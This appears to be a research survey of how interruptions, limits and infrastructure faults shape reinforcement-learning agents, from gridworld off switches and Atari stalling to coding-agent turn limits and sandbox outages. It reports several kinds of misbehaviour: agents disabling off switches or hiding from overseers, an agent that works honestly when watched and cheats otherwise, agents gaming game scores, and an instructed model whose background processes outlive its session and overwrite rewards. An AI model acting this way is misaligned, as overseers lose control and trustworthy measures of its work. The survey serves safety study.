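Language-model training also usually works from total reward. Langlois and Everitt proved that a pure reward-maximizing method takes full account of any interference with its actions. According to them, it can respond by changing its surroundings, for example by disabling the switch or hiding from an overseer, or by changing its own behavior to avoid triggering the interference.

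In their main experiment, an agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring for one extra point. Working in reality earned more reward. Whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation, and if the simulated agent cheated, the supervisor forced the real agent to abort and lose 3 points. Q-learning cheated in both places, and the supervisor caught it every time. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to work honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality, which earned the most reward. The world had only three states and a few actions, so this policy was easy to find.

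Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In another grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it. Each algorithm either accounted for interference with its actions or ignored it, whether a supervisor or the agent itself had caused it. Langlois and Everitt noted that an algorithm can get both cases right only if the designer decides which kinds of interference it should learn from. Designers of coding environments face a similar decision, because they want an agent to learn from an endless loop it wrote but not from an engineer's decision to stop the job.

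### Training agents to be indifferent to length

Another approach is to change the reward so that the agent has no preference about how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues did this with DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same situation 32 times in a row. Each time, its score depends on how close it comes to the best possible result for the length it chose, and the score drops if it has already chosen that length often. The agent scores highest by varying the length at random and doing the best work possible at each length.

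The first tests of DReST used agents that collect coins in small grids, where stepping on a button delays shutdown. In each grid, agents trained with a conventional reward chose the same episode length almost every time. Agents trained with DReST varied the length and, in grids they had not seen before, collected a larger share of the coins available at each length.

They then trained two 8-billion-parameter language models on 2,048 short written scenarios. In one scenario, a model writing a policy memo can keep its default running time and score 7 or 6, or request more time and score 10 or 8. Before training, the Qwen model put 99.5% of its probability on the longer options and the Llama model put 79%. After training, both put close to 50% on them.

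The transfer test used a different kind of choice. In an example about drafting a mayor's speech, the model has a 60% chance of shutdown at an early point, where its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of shutdown at a later point, where it would score 9. The model can change these odds to 30% and 70%, but its score then drops by one point in either case. Its expected score is $0.6\times4+0.4\times9=6.0$ if it leaves the odds alone and $0.3\times3+0.7\times8=6.5$ if it changes them. Changing the odds is like choosing Plan B, since the model does slightly worse work in return for a better chance of running longer.

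Before training, paying was the most likely choice on 59% of 500 such prompts for Qwen and on 53% for Llama. After training, these shares fell to 1% and 0%, and the average probability of paying fell by about half. Llama may have overgeneralized, because it also became less likely to influence shutdown in control scenarios where doing so would have improved its score at every length.

On October 7, 2026, Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the answer options had partly driven their earlier language-model results, including all the Qwen and Llama figures given here. A model that tends to pick a particular position in a list can appear to favor or avoid influencing shutdown for reasons unrelated to shutdown. They reran the experiments with four other models, randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. They report that the new models still learned to be indifferent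 to length and useful in unfamiliar contexts. The original percentages are best read as evidence that the method has some effect in the intended direction, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The original tests also measured the probabilities that the models gave to listed answers, not the actions of an agent on a machine.

Thorstad objects that technical solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. In the policy-memo example, a model that picks the two lengths equally often and does its best at each averages 8.5, when it could always have scored 10. Cullen and colleagues count that model as perfectly useful because they measure performance relative to the chosen length. They argue that their method adds little training time, but they plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense in later work.

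Cullen and colleagues also suggest that companies take the environments they already planned to use, which the proposal describes in passing as deterministic, and add visible ways for the agent to affect how long it runs, such as requesting more time or spending resources to stay operational. They hope that agents trained this way will work normally in environments where they cannot change the length, and will refuse to spend resources to influence shutdown in deployment, where events are uncertain. Their proposal suggests they don't expect ordinary environments to contain many such controls already, but they did not measure this. Environments with crashes and overloaded machines are also not strictly deterministic.

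### Avoidance that the agent never tries

All of these small worlds place the off switch or the delay button within a few steps of the agent, so an agent that moves at random will eventually step on it. It is much harder to assume that an agent in a sandbox with a full operating system will find such a control by exploring. Avoidance that never appears in a rollout gets no reinforcement, as the first section explained, and rare avoidance gets very little.

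If the agent uses Plan B with probability $p$, the average push toward it is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward. At $p=1/2$, that factor is 0.25. If the agent uses Plan B in only one rollout in 10,000, the factor is about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, the agent would then try Plan B about ten times, far fewer than the thousands needed to distinguish its small advantage from noise.

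The number of tries an agent needs to learn to avoid an interruption depends on how common the interruption is. Suppose a time limit stops seven rollouts in a group of eight, and the eighth gets around the limit and passes. The group mean is 1/8, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.875, and a handful of such cases could change the model noticeably. If the limit stops one rollout and the other seven pass, each passing rollout has an advantage of only 0.125. If it stops all eight, every reward and advantage is 0, so the agent learns nothing from the group about how to avoid the limit.

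Interruptions can also prevent exploration directly. Langlois and Everitt note that when something overrides an agent's actions, the usual method of mixing in random actions no longer guarantees that the agent will try everything. For example, a supervisor who blocks every attempt to open a certain file prevents the agent from learning what opening it would achieve.

Language models explore differently from the agents in the grids, because they sample actions that are already likely under their current policy. This makes it easy for them to discover ordinary ways to avoid a timeout, such as running shorter commands or putting a slow job in the background. Disabling the script that enforces the timeout takes a specific series of actions that most rollouts will never contain. So under a scored time limit, the derivation predicts that models will learn a good deal of time management and much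 less tampering.

That prediction could fail for a model that already tends to tamper when reinforcement learning begins. Such models have learned from their earlier training on text how operating systems stop programs, so they don't need to discover the method by chance. If a model disables the script in 1% of its rollouts from the beginning, a run of 100,000 rollouts contains about 1,000 examples for training to reinforce, provided that tampering increases reward and nobody penalizes it.

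## Game-playing agents that pause or stall

Video games give an agent plenty of practice at avoiding an ending. An Atari game usually ends when the player loses its last life, so nearly every rollout includes an ending, after which the agent can't score any more points. The agent can postpone the ending with ordinary actions that are easy to find by chance, such as pressing a pause button or leaving the joystick alone.

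Much of the evidence comes from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), software that turns dozens of Atari 2600 games into training tasks. At each step, the agent's reward is typically the change in the game score.

### The paused Tetris game

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a program that paused Tetris just before it would have lost and never resumed play. Murphy published the work on April 1 at a humorous conference but assured readers that it was real.

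One part of Murphy's program analyzed a short recording of him playing. He did not give the program the rules of any game or tell it that losing is bad. The Nintendo console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games keep facts such as the score and the level at fixed places in it. The program looked for values that tended to rise as Murphy played and treated increases in them as progress. It compared the most important value first and used the others to break ties, so world 2, level 1 counts as further along than world 1, level 4.

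Another part searched for button presses that would raise these values. It ran the game in an emulator, so it could save the exact state, try inputs and go back. It kept 40 possible continuations, each between 50 and 800 frames long (800 frames is about 13 seconds of play). To choose its next ten frames of input, it tried the first ten frames of each continuation, played all 40 continuations from each resulting state, and used the ten frames that seemed likely to lead to the most progress.

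The program built its continuations mainly from ten-frame snippets of Murphy's button presses. The snippets included Start, which he had pressed to get through the menus and which pauses the game during play.

The program played Tetris badly and never completed a line. It stacked pieces quickly without fitting them together, and Murphy suspected it did this because placing a piece earns a few points. When the next piece would have ended the game, the program pressed Start and left the game paused.

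Murphy's remarks about other games suggest why the program paused. It registered a loss only when values in memory decreased, as they do when Mario dies and returns to an earlier point. With the Tetris stack near the top, letting the piece land would probably have led to such a decrease, and pausing prevented it. Murphy also thought that a paused game probably counted as modest progress, because some values, such as the position in the music, kept advancing.

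In Bubble Bobble, the same program used the pause button more productively. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, discarding poor continuations until it found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters.

Murphy also had to prevent stalling that didn't involve the pause button. He noted that Mario could avoid danger for a long time by waiting at the start of the level until time ran out, so the program also had to look for continuations that led somewhere good. During development, the snippet "press no buttons" sometimes took over every continuation because waiting raised some internal counters, so he limited the weight of each snippet and kept some continuations fully random.

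The Tetris program found the pause by looking ahead within one game, so it needed no history of lost games. It adjusted how often it tried each snippet, but it was not a trained policy. The case is therefore weak evidence about what training teaches, but better evidence that a planner with a flawed measure of progress can find a way to avoid losing without training. A language model that reasons about consequences before acting might do something similar, as the commenter in the first section feared.

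### Agents that learned to stall

Trained agents have stalled too. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that in Pitfall! and Tennis, random play is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simpler agents learn that staying put is the best policy in the short run. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns not to serve in Tennis.

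Suppose that a point won is worth 1, a point lost is worth −1, and the agent wins a fraction $p$ of the points it plays. Each point is then worth on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

A beginner that wins one point in ten loses 0.8 per point on average, while an agent that never serves loses nothing. Serving earns a higher score than not serving only if the agent wins more than half its points, but an agent that never serves gets no practice. Machado and colleagues add that more advanced agents sometimes overcome this problem.

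The Tennis agent avoids losing points by making the match last longer. Both reports mention this behavior only briefly while discussing other problems, so they don't establish how common it is. An agent may also be idle because it doesn't know how to play. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents could get stuck for a long time in games such as Breakout because they hadn't pressed the button that starts play. On the screen, such an agent might look much like one that had learned to avoid losing.

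*StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced a training environment built by DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard, describes a clearer case. Agents played the full strategy game against its easiest built-in opponent. A win earned 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the environment declared a tie after 30 minutes. No agent learned to win even one game. The most successful one avoided constant losses by learning to lift its buildings and move them out of the enemy's range, which made it hard for the opponent to win before time ran out.

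The agent learned this strategy through training with A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C, which was used to train the agent that learned to disable the off switch in the gridworld. The researchers did 100 training runs for each design, so the most successful agent's behavior may not have been typical.

Other agents in the same study received the in-game score as their reward. Most of them left their workers mining and built nothing more. They did this to protect a steady income rather than to delay a defeat, though it might also look like stalling.

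### Time limits for games that never end

A match could last forever if nobody serves. The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers end an episode after a chosen number of frames. Its creators, quoted by Toromanoff and colleagues, say that a small number of games might otherwise never end. Machado and colleagues used a limit of 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, while many other researchers used 30 minutes.

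Toromanoff and colleagues objected to both limits. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score mainly depends on how long the researchers let it play. Several leading algorithms had almost identical scores on Atlantis because they all reached the time limit. In the researchers' tests, the Rainbow algorithm's mean score was about 15% of the human world record with a five-minute limit and 25% with no ordinary limit.

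They also argued that a time limit doesn't prevent stalling, because agents trained with one still learn to do nothing in Tennis. The limit saves computing time, but it ends the match without taking away any points, so refusing to serve still earns 0.

Their alternative was to end an episode after five minutes without any reward, with an overall limit of 100 hours. This also dealt with an emulator bug that could freeze the game BattleZone. In one such freeze, more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

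The five-minute rule doesn't catch an agent that keeps earning small rewards. In Bank Heist, an agent discovered that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed levels, and collected that bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Unlike agents that sit idle or stall to avoid a loss, these had found a small, reliable source of points and stopped looking for a larger one.

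*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defends the 30-minute limit partly because an agent can stall forever, for example by going around in circles in Kangaroo. The limit also favors agents that score quickly and hides how long an agent can survive, so the disagreement is partly about what a benchmark should measure.

Agents don't always learn to prolong a game, even when doing so would help them. In River Raid, the player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect it to keep flying longer. Toromanoff and colleagues report that general-purpose agents don't recognize the fuel as useful, so they die quickly. Dying is frequent, harmful and avoidable here, but an agent may still fail to learn to avoid it because the benefit of collecting fuel comes later than the points for shooting it.

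### Dying on purpose

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that learned to get itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1, so that it repeats part of that level and earns more points than it would on Level 2. They credit the discovery of this exploit to earlier work by Bellemare and colleagues.

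Suppose an agent can earn 1,000 points by losing a life to replay the stretch, but hasn't mastered Level 2 and would earn only 300 points there before losing that life anyway. Dying on Level 1 then gives it a higher score. The agent, whose reward is the game score, learned to avoid promotion to the harder level by dying at the right time. Saunders and colleagues call this strategy a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's play lower its score, even though a very different way of playing would raise it.

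The Road Runner agent has extra lives, so losing one doesn't end its rollout. Some researchers end a training episode at every lost life, even though the game continues. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach an agent to avoid death, but they cite evidence that it can also harm performance, and they recommend ending the episode only when the game is over. If an episode ended at each lost life, the Road Runner agent would get no credit for the points it earned in the replay, so the exploit would no longer increase its reward.

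Road Runner shows why Orseau and Armstrong worried about agents that seek interruptions as well as agents that resist them. If a reset returned a coding agent to an easy, high-reward part of its task, training could teach it to cause resets.

### Language models playing games

Language models have behaved similarly in recent tests. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests models on commercial video games, lists conditions for ending a run early, including the agent quitting the emulator or locking the game, staying on exactly the same screen for more than 100 steps, and spending $30 (about 2,000 steps) without reaching a new checkpoint. The spending limit was mainly meant to stop long loops, such as one in Doom II where the agent kept returning to the same places.

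These rules cover what happened on the screen but not why. A model that quits a game may have pressed the wrong keys, and a screen may freeze because the model couldn't work out how to continue. Neither quitting nor a frozen screen is good evidence that a model was trying to avoid a loss.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well agents improve with experience in unfamiliar games. In one game, players combine ingredients to make more valuable gems. After several failed attempts in one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 concluded that higher-value gems could not be made and kept repeating recipes it knew. This behavior most resembles the Bank Heist loop, because the model was settling for a small, reliable gain rather than avoiding an ending.

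### Why a coding agent has less to gain from stalling

In Tetris, Tennis and StarCraft II, the agent was losing, losing would have counted against it, and it could do something that scored better than losing. An ordinary coding task with a single outcome reward usually offers no such option.

| Task | Score for losing | Score for stalling | Way to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Probably a fall in the program's measure of progress | Probably a small rise | Press Start |
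| Tennis | Negative for each lost point | 0 | Never serve |
| StarCraft II | −1 | 0, for a tie | Move buildings out of reach |
| Coding task scored 1 or 0 | 0 | 0, if the system scores timeouts | Run slow commands or wait |

A wrong patch and an unfinished one both earn 0, so a coding agent gains nothing by stalling until time runs out. Submitting a patch with a 5% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.05, which is better than waiting.

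Designers could change this by accident. If a broken patch lost 1 point, the agent would face the same choice as the Tennis player, and submitting would raise its expected score only when the patch was more likely than not to pass. Discarding timed-out rollouts while scoring wrong patches as 0 could have a similar effect. An agent that recognized a task it couldn't solve and let the time run out would keep its failure out of the update, much as the StarCraft agent turned losses into ties.

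Pausing Tetris freezes the falling piece that threatens the player. In a software project, nothing gets worse while the agent waits, and the threat is the limit on its run. Waiting uses up a clock limit, and the agent usually can't pause the clock because the harness that enforces the limit runs outside the sandbox.

These games are a poor guide to how a coding agent would treat its time limit. Reaching the limit either did not hurt the Tennis and StarCraft agents or saved them from a loss, but a coding agent that reaches it with unfinished work usually fails its task.

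## Turn, token and time limits

Budget limits are probably the most common interruption-like event in agent training, because designers usually cap every rollout in advance, while machines fail only some of the time. An agent that works slowly enough will always reach the cap.

These limits vary widely. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) trained a coding agent limited to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes per rollout. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) gave small coding models five minutes per task.

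When several limits apply, how the agent works determines which one it reaches first. SWE-Master allows 150 turns, and its token and time budgets average 720 tokens and 36 seconds per turn. An agent that reads long files will run out of tokens before turns, and one that keeps running slow tests will run out of time.

A cap affects training only if rollouts reach it. Early in SWE-Master's training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns or tokens. In a run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, the token cap stopped only 0.18% of rollouts.

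### Correct work that scored zero

Song and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that solved about 6% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software problems. They first trained it to imitate successful rollouts by two stronger models, leaving out any longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens. This raised its score to 57.8%. They then applied reinforcement learning, with four rollouts per task and a reward of 1 if the submitted patch passed every test and 0 otherwise.

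Early in this stage, the model sometimes kept writing and revising its own unit tests without submitting a patch. The rollouts that ran out of turns or tokens earned a reward of 0. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

The researchers then ran the official tests on the code from the cut-off rollouts, and about 24.3% of it passed. So in roughly 5% of all rollouts (0.20 × 0.243), the agent had solved the task but scored zero because it never submitted. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's lack of confidence, which led it to check finished work repeatedly. Some of the tests it wrote were also stricter than the task required.

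In the other 15% of rollouts, the code would have failed as it stood, though the agent might have fixed some of it with more time. The limit therefore reduced the agent's reward in at least 5% and at most 20% of rollouts. Even 5% is substantial relative to the number of successes. The later, stable run began with an average reward of about 0.35, which suggests that roughly one correct patch in eight would have received no reward under the original scoring.

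When a rollout reaches a limit, the harness now submits the code in its current state, and a correct patch earns 0.5 instead of 1. After every turn, the harness also reports how many steps remain. If a container fails to start, the system masks the rollout, because the agent did not cause the failure. With these changes, the average reward rose steadily and the final model solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

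It is not clear which part of the original method caused the collapse. Song and colleagues blame the zero scores, which they say failed to reinforce useful partial work. But in the experiment comparing the old and new methods, the run that collapsed both scored cut-off rollouts as 0 and masked them. That combination came from DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent whose developers had found that it made training more stable.

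What an agent learns from a limit depends on which explanation is right. If zero scores enter the update, they discourage whatever the cut-off rollouts were doing, and the model should gradually learn to submit sooner. If the system masks those rollouts, the update doesn't directly discourage endless retesting. The new method both changed the scores and removed the mask, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Song and colleagues suggest that the recipe worked for DeepSWE because its developers skipped the imitation stage and trained on easier tasks.

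### Submit now or keep working

Suppose an agent has a patch that will pass 50% of the time if it submits now. Further work would raise this to 70%, but there is a 40% chance that a limit will end the rollout before the agent submits. For simplicity, assume the patch is just as good when the limit interrupts the agent.

| Scoring of a cut-off rollout | Expected reward for continuing | Better choice |
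|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Submit now |
| Half credit for a correct patch | 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Continue |
| Full credit for a correct patch | 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.70 | Continue |

Submitting now is worth 0.50 and continuing is worth 0.42 if cut-off rollouts score zero, so zero scoring teaches the agent to submit the weaker patch. Half credit for cut-off rollouts makes continuing the better choice. The agent should continue when the risk of a cut-off is below about 29% under zero scoring and below about 57% under half credit. Even if the interrupted patch were no better than the current one, continuing under half credit would be worth 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.52.

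Half credit still penalizes interruption, because a correct patch earns 1 if the agent submits it and 0.5 if the harness does. The agent therefore gains by ending the rollout before the limit does. The easiest way to avoid this interruption is to stop voluntarily, and doing so hardly counts as resisting being stopped.

As in SkyRL-Agent, each rollout's baseline is the mean reward of the others in its group, which here has four rollouts. If all four produce correct patches but one runs out of turns, giving that rollout half credit instead of none changes its advantage from −1 to −0.5 and the others' from +1/3 to +1/6. The update still favors submitting on time, but half as strongly.

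If only the cut-off rollout is correct, zero scoring gives all four rollouts the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. Half credit gives the cut-off rollout an advantage of +0.5, so training makes its behavior more likely, including whatever used up its turns. Half credit can therefore teach the model to persist on hard tasks and to submit on time on easy ones.

If cut-offs occurred at random, a 20% rate would put at least one in 59% of groups of four rollouts ($1-0.8^4$). They probably cluster on hard tasks, which would lower that share and produce more groups with several cut-offs.

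### Deadlines the agent can see

In the worked example, continuing is risky because the agent does not know when the limit will arrive. An agent that can see the turn count could work until the last turn and then submit, for an expected reward of 0.70, which is higher than its expected reward with half credit and no warning.

SWE-Master's message gives the current step, the maximum and the number of steps left. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which such information helped agents plan, and they hoped it would lead the model to settle on a solution sooner. The message covers only turns, however, so a long file or a slow test could still use up another budget without warning.

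With a visible turn limit, extra steps carry no penalty until the last few, whereas the constant risk per step discussed earlier favors short plans from the beginning.

The trained model's rollouts grew longer during training. In evaluation, with the same limit of 150 turns, they were most often 120 to 140 turns long, while the model that had only learned by imitation tended to submit earlier. The trained model used most of the additional turns to run commands and edit code. It seems to have learned to use most of its turns and submit shortly before the limit. But half credit also rewards persistence, so the message may explain only part of the change.

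Much of that extra work brought little benefit. Song and colleagues tested the finished models with limits from 25 to 150 turns, and the share of problems solved leveled off after about 125. The reward did not depend on length, so training did not discourage the model from using the extra turns.

Other models do stop early. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave already trained AI agents several hours to build parts of an AI system from minimal starting code. In one task, an agent had 12 hours to write software that serves a large language model to users. Four runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at reduced reasoning effort ended after 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 hours, despite instructions to use all 12.

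The runs that stopped sooner also produced less profitable servers. The server from the 7.2-hour run earned a simulated $7.31 per GPU-hour, compared with $11.07 for the one from the 9.4-hour run. The researchers attribute the gap to design choices as well as time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol usually worked until minutes before the deadline, but in one run it misread the elapsed time and stopped after 7.5 hours.

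A similar problem appeared in a task where agents prepared a small model for later training. Four runs used only 1.7 to 4.2 of their 12 hours. The causes included declaring the work finished too soon, misreading the clock and ending the session while a training job was still running.

These are evaluations of finished products, so they don't show how any particular training limit affected the agents. An agent that strongly valued staying in operation would be unlikely to give up eight hours of permitted running time, but an agent can also stop because it believes the work is done. The misread clocks show that a time limit can change behavior even when nothing is enforcing it, since the agent acts on its own estimate of the time left.

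### Five minutes per task

The SWE-MiniSandbox experiments had a much tighter limit, giving the agent 300 seconds to work in each rollout. Yuan and colleagues trained three small models both in containers and in a lightweight sandbox meant to replace them. The reward was 0 unless the agent successfully submitted a patch, even if its fix was correct.

The agents used most of the time available, with the average rollout spending between 228 and 277 seconds on interaction across the six runs. If no rollout went past 300 seconds, at least 62% of the rollouts in the run that averaged 277 seconds lasted 240 seconds or more. The averages don't show how many rollouts were cut off, but most in that run would have reached the last minute of their allowance, when one slow command could lose the agent the whole reward.

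The harness stopped waiting for a command after 60 seconds, which happened 0.8 to 0.9 times per rollout in containers and 0.3 to 0.4 times in the lightweight sandbox. Each of these waits used a fifth of the total time budget. In containers, they took up about 20% of the average rollout's working time.

The same starting model, trained on the same tasks, averaged 0.83 command timeouts in containers and 0.34 in the lightweight sandbox, so the execution environment seems to have caused many of these delays. An agent could still reduce its exposure to them by running a single test instead of the whole suite, or by submitting a first version early. Scored limits like this one should reward both habits.

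### Longer rollouts after training

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make agents faster. One task in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark gives an AI agent 12 hours to build a training system and use it to make GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, better at working in a terminal. The researchers tested each trained version on 73 terminal tasks with a limit of 600 seconds.

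The untrained model never reached the limit. Most of the trained versions reached it on 4 to 22 of the 73 tasks (5 to 30%). Claude Opus 5, one of the agents that built a training system, found that its version of the model averaged 29.6 turns on held-out tasks, up from 19.4 before training. In the system built by Opus 5.5, the share of rollouts longer than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%.

The longer rollouts often helped. The version trained by Opus 5 timed out on 17 tasks but still solved 50, more than any other version, whereas the untrained model solved 32. Training should have discouraged these long attempts if timeouts had been penalized heavily enough, but the 600-second limit applied to the test. The benchmark's human-built reference system allowed 5,400 seconds per rollout during training. A model trained under such a loose limit can learn to be thorough without being penalized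 for the time it takes, and then run out of time under a tighter limit.

GPT-6.1 Sol's system spent 300 seconds collecting each batch, then aborted any unfinished rollouts and dropped every group that contained one, so the agent never trained on an interrupted rollout. This rule also removes tasks that regularly take longer than five minutes from training.

Training can also make a model worse at staying within its limits. A faulty training system built by MiniMax M3 produced a model that often failed to stop reasoning. In 74 of 100 SWE-bench tests, at least one of the model's replies reached the 8,192-token cap without issuing a command, up from 24 before training. The system used only 72 rollouts for training, including 26 cancelled attempts that it recorded as failures. It also had several other serious errors, so it is impossible to tell how much those 26 contributed.

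### Timeouts in an evaluation

The largest count of timeouts here comes from Terminal-Bench, but it was recorded during evaluation, when the model was not being trained. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. More than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though the two harnesses ran different models.

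The benchmark grades timed-out attempts on whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of them passed. SWE-Master's equivalent pass rate was about twice as high, perhaps because its agent had been polishing finished work. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is loose.

The researchers gave a subset of agents up to 32 times the normal time limit to find out whether they had failed because they were slow or because they could not solve the tasks. Few timeouts remained, except with the smallest models, and most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents could not solve even with extra time. The longer limit made a large difference to slow combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points lower with the benchmark's own harness than with OpenAI's Codex, and extra time closed most of that gap.

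These percentages exclude attempts that failed for reasons such as a sandbox crash, an authentication error or an interruption at the model provider. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out these attempts, roughly 27% of the total, before counting. If 40% of the remaining attempts failed and half of those failures were timeouts, timeouts would make up only about 15% of all attempts, fewer than the infrastructure failures. Some of the filtered attempts failed before the agent started work, so they were not interruptions in the sense used here. Even so, the 27% figure is a reason to be cautious about the claim that budget limits are the most common interruption.

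### Whether an agent could give itself more time

An agent under a scored limit can gain from more time. In the worked example, removing the limit raises its expected reward to 0.70. If cut-off rollouts score 0, its best alternative is to submit now for 0.50, so an extension adds 0.20. The extension adds 0.14 under half credit and nothing under full credit, because a cut-off then doesn't lower the reward.

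Raising a limit helps some agents more than others. SWE-Master's results leveled off after about 125 turns, so a limit of 200 would probably have helped its agent little. More time raised GPT-5.4's score in Terminal-Bench's own harness by nearly 20 points.

SWE-Master's agent could run shell commands, edit files and submit, but none of these actions gave it more turns. Its commands ran in containers on different machines from the model. To change the turn limit, it would probably have had to break out of its container and alter the training software, and fixing a bug required nothing like that.

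SWE-MiniSandbox puts the agent closer to that software. It needs no separate container servers, and it isolates each agent's files from the rest of the machine with weaker barriers than containers do. Yuan and colleagues warn that this makes it less suitable for untrusted or malicious code. The weaker barriers also make it easier to tamper with a limit.

The closest example of an agent outlasting a limit comes from deliberate attacks on Harbor. Zhou and colleagues had language models devise ways to cheat in their benchmark and instructed another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, to carry them out. In some attacks, the agent started a hidden background process while otherwise working normally. The process kept running after the agent's session ended and interfered with the scoring, in one case by overwriting the reward. The researchers' own version of Harbor blocked these attacks by stopping every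 process at the end of the session.

The agent was told to cheat, so the attacks don't show how often a model would try this unprompted. The process gave the agent no extra turns, but it continued the agent's work after the harness should have stopped it, and it raised the reward. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks like theirs could learn dangerous behavior in this way.

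## How often crashes and infrastructure faults hit rollouts

The 27% of attempts that Buchanan and colleagues filtered out came from an evaluation. Training has the same kinds of faults, but developers rarely publish how often they occur. The few published figures are hard to compare because one team counted rollouts that contained a fault, another counted failed requests for a sandbox, and a third sorted its failures by component without giving a total.

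### An audit that found faults in 16% of rollouts

The highest published rate for rollouts themselves comes from the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. While training the previous version, the team saw frequent crashes and a slowly rising reward. They first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it and trying variants. After they increased the number of training samples and monitored the process more closely, they found that many of the failures came from the sandboxes. In a sample of early rollouts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

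One cause was nearly full disks. Each task needs a container image, a packaged copy of the software project and everything it depends on. Training loaded many large images at once, and disk use on the sandbox machines peaked at about 95%. The machines then deleted unused files almost continuously, which slowed some sandboxes until they timed out, spoiling 6 to 7% of all rollouts. The team changed its software to remove an image early if the next training steps were unlikely to need it. Disk use fell to about 60%, and timeouts to below 1% of rollouts.

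Wrong test results affected another 6 to 7% of samples. When the team's software started a remote sandbox, it could overwrite some of the system's settings. Some test programs then read the wrong values, which effectively reversed the reward. After a fix, this rate also fell below 1%.

If the timeouts and wrong test results rarely hit the same rollout, they account for 12 to 14 of the 16 percentage points. Only the timeouts stop an agent early, because a wrong test result corrupts the reward after the agent has finished. So probably 6 to 10% of the early rollouts were interrupted.

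Some sandbox faults were harder to classify. In the worst cases, one error left the agent reading empty output for about 40 more steps, unable to see what its commands did.

After the team fixed most of these problems, the overall rate fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team also deliberately injects some failures, such as missing dependencies and commands that fail temporarily, so that the model learns to keep diagnosing a problem. A raw count of errors in the logs would therefore include both accidental and deliberate failures.

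### Three million sandboxes at Amazon

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon engineers, gives more detailed counts for a service that creates sandboxes for agent training on a shared cluster. From 3 to 17 October 2026, the service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs on software tasks. Agents worked in about 1.24 million of these, and the other 1.89 million ran the tests that graded the agents' patches.

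The engineers divided the runs into four campaigns, A to D. For the first three, they estimated availability, the share of session starts with no sandbox failure in the logs. It was 99.73% in campaign A, 96.98% in B and 91.16% in C. The system retried each failed start once. After the retry, an estimated 99.98% of rollouts in A, 99.65% in B and at least 96.69% in C had a sandbox.

Of the 40,039 failures logged in campaign C, 39,834 occurred because Kubernetes, the system that assigns containers to machines, refused to create a sandbox. The cluster's operators had configured Kubernetes to send each request for a new container through small checking services called admission webhooks, and it refused requests when it could not reach these services. The engineers traced the refusals to the webhooks by examining a sample of the full error records. Another 203 failures were sandboxes that did not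 become ready in time. The last two were a sandbox that the cluster evicted and one whose control program could not be reached.

At most two of these logged failures could therefore have stopped a working agent, because in the others the agent had not started. A rollout without any actions has none for the update to discourage, and Amazon's training system retries such sessions and never scores them 0.

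In the published counts, retries failed more often than first attempts. In campaign C, about 6% of first attempts and 54% of retries failed. The figures were 2.8% and 13% in B, and 0.25% and 9% in A. An outage that blocks a request has often not ended by the time the system tries again.

In campaign D, only 69.5% of recorded starts (720,332 of 1,036,028) obtained a sandbox. The engineers counted every retry as a new start, so this does not mean that 30% of rollouts were lost. A rollout that failed to start nine times during an outage and then ran normally would appear as nine failures and one success. Problems with the admission system affected 12 of the 39 runs. The other 27 obtained a sandbox on 99.7% of starts, which implies a rate of about 42% for the affected runs.

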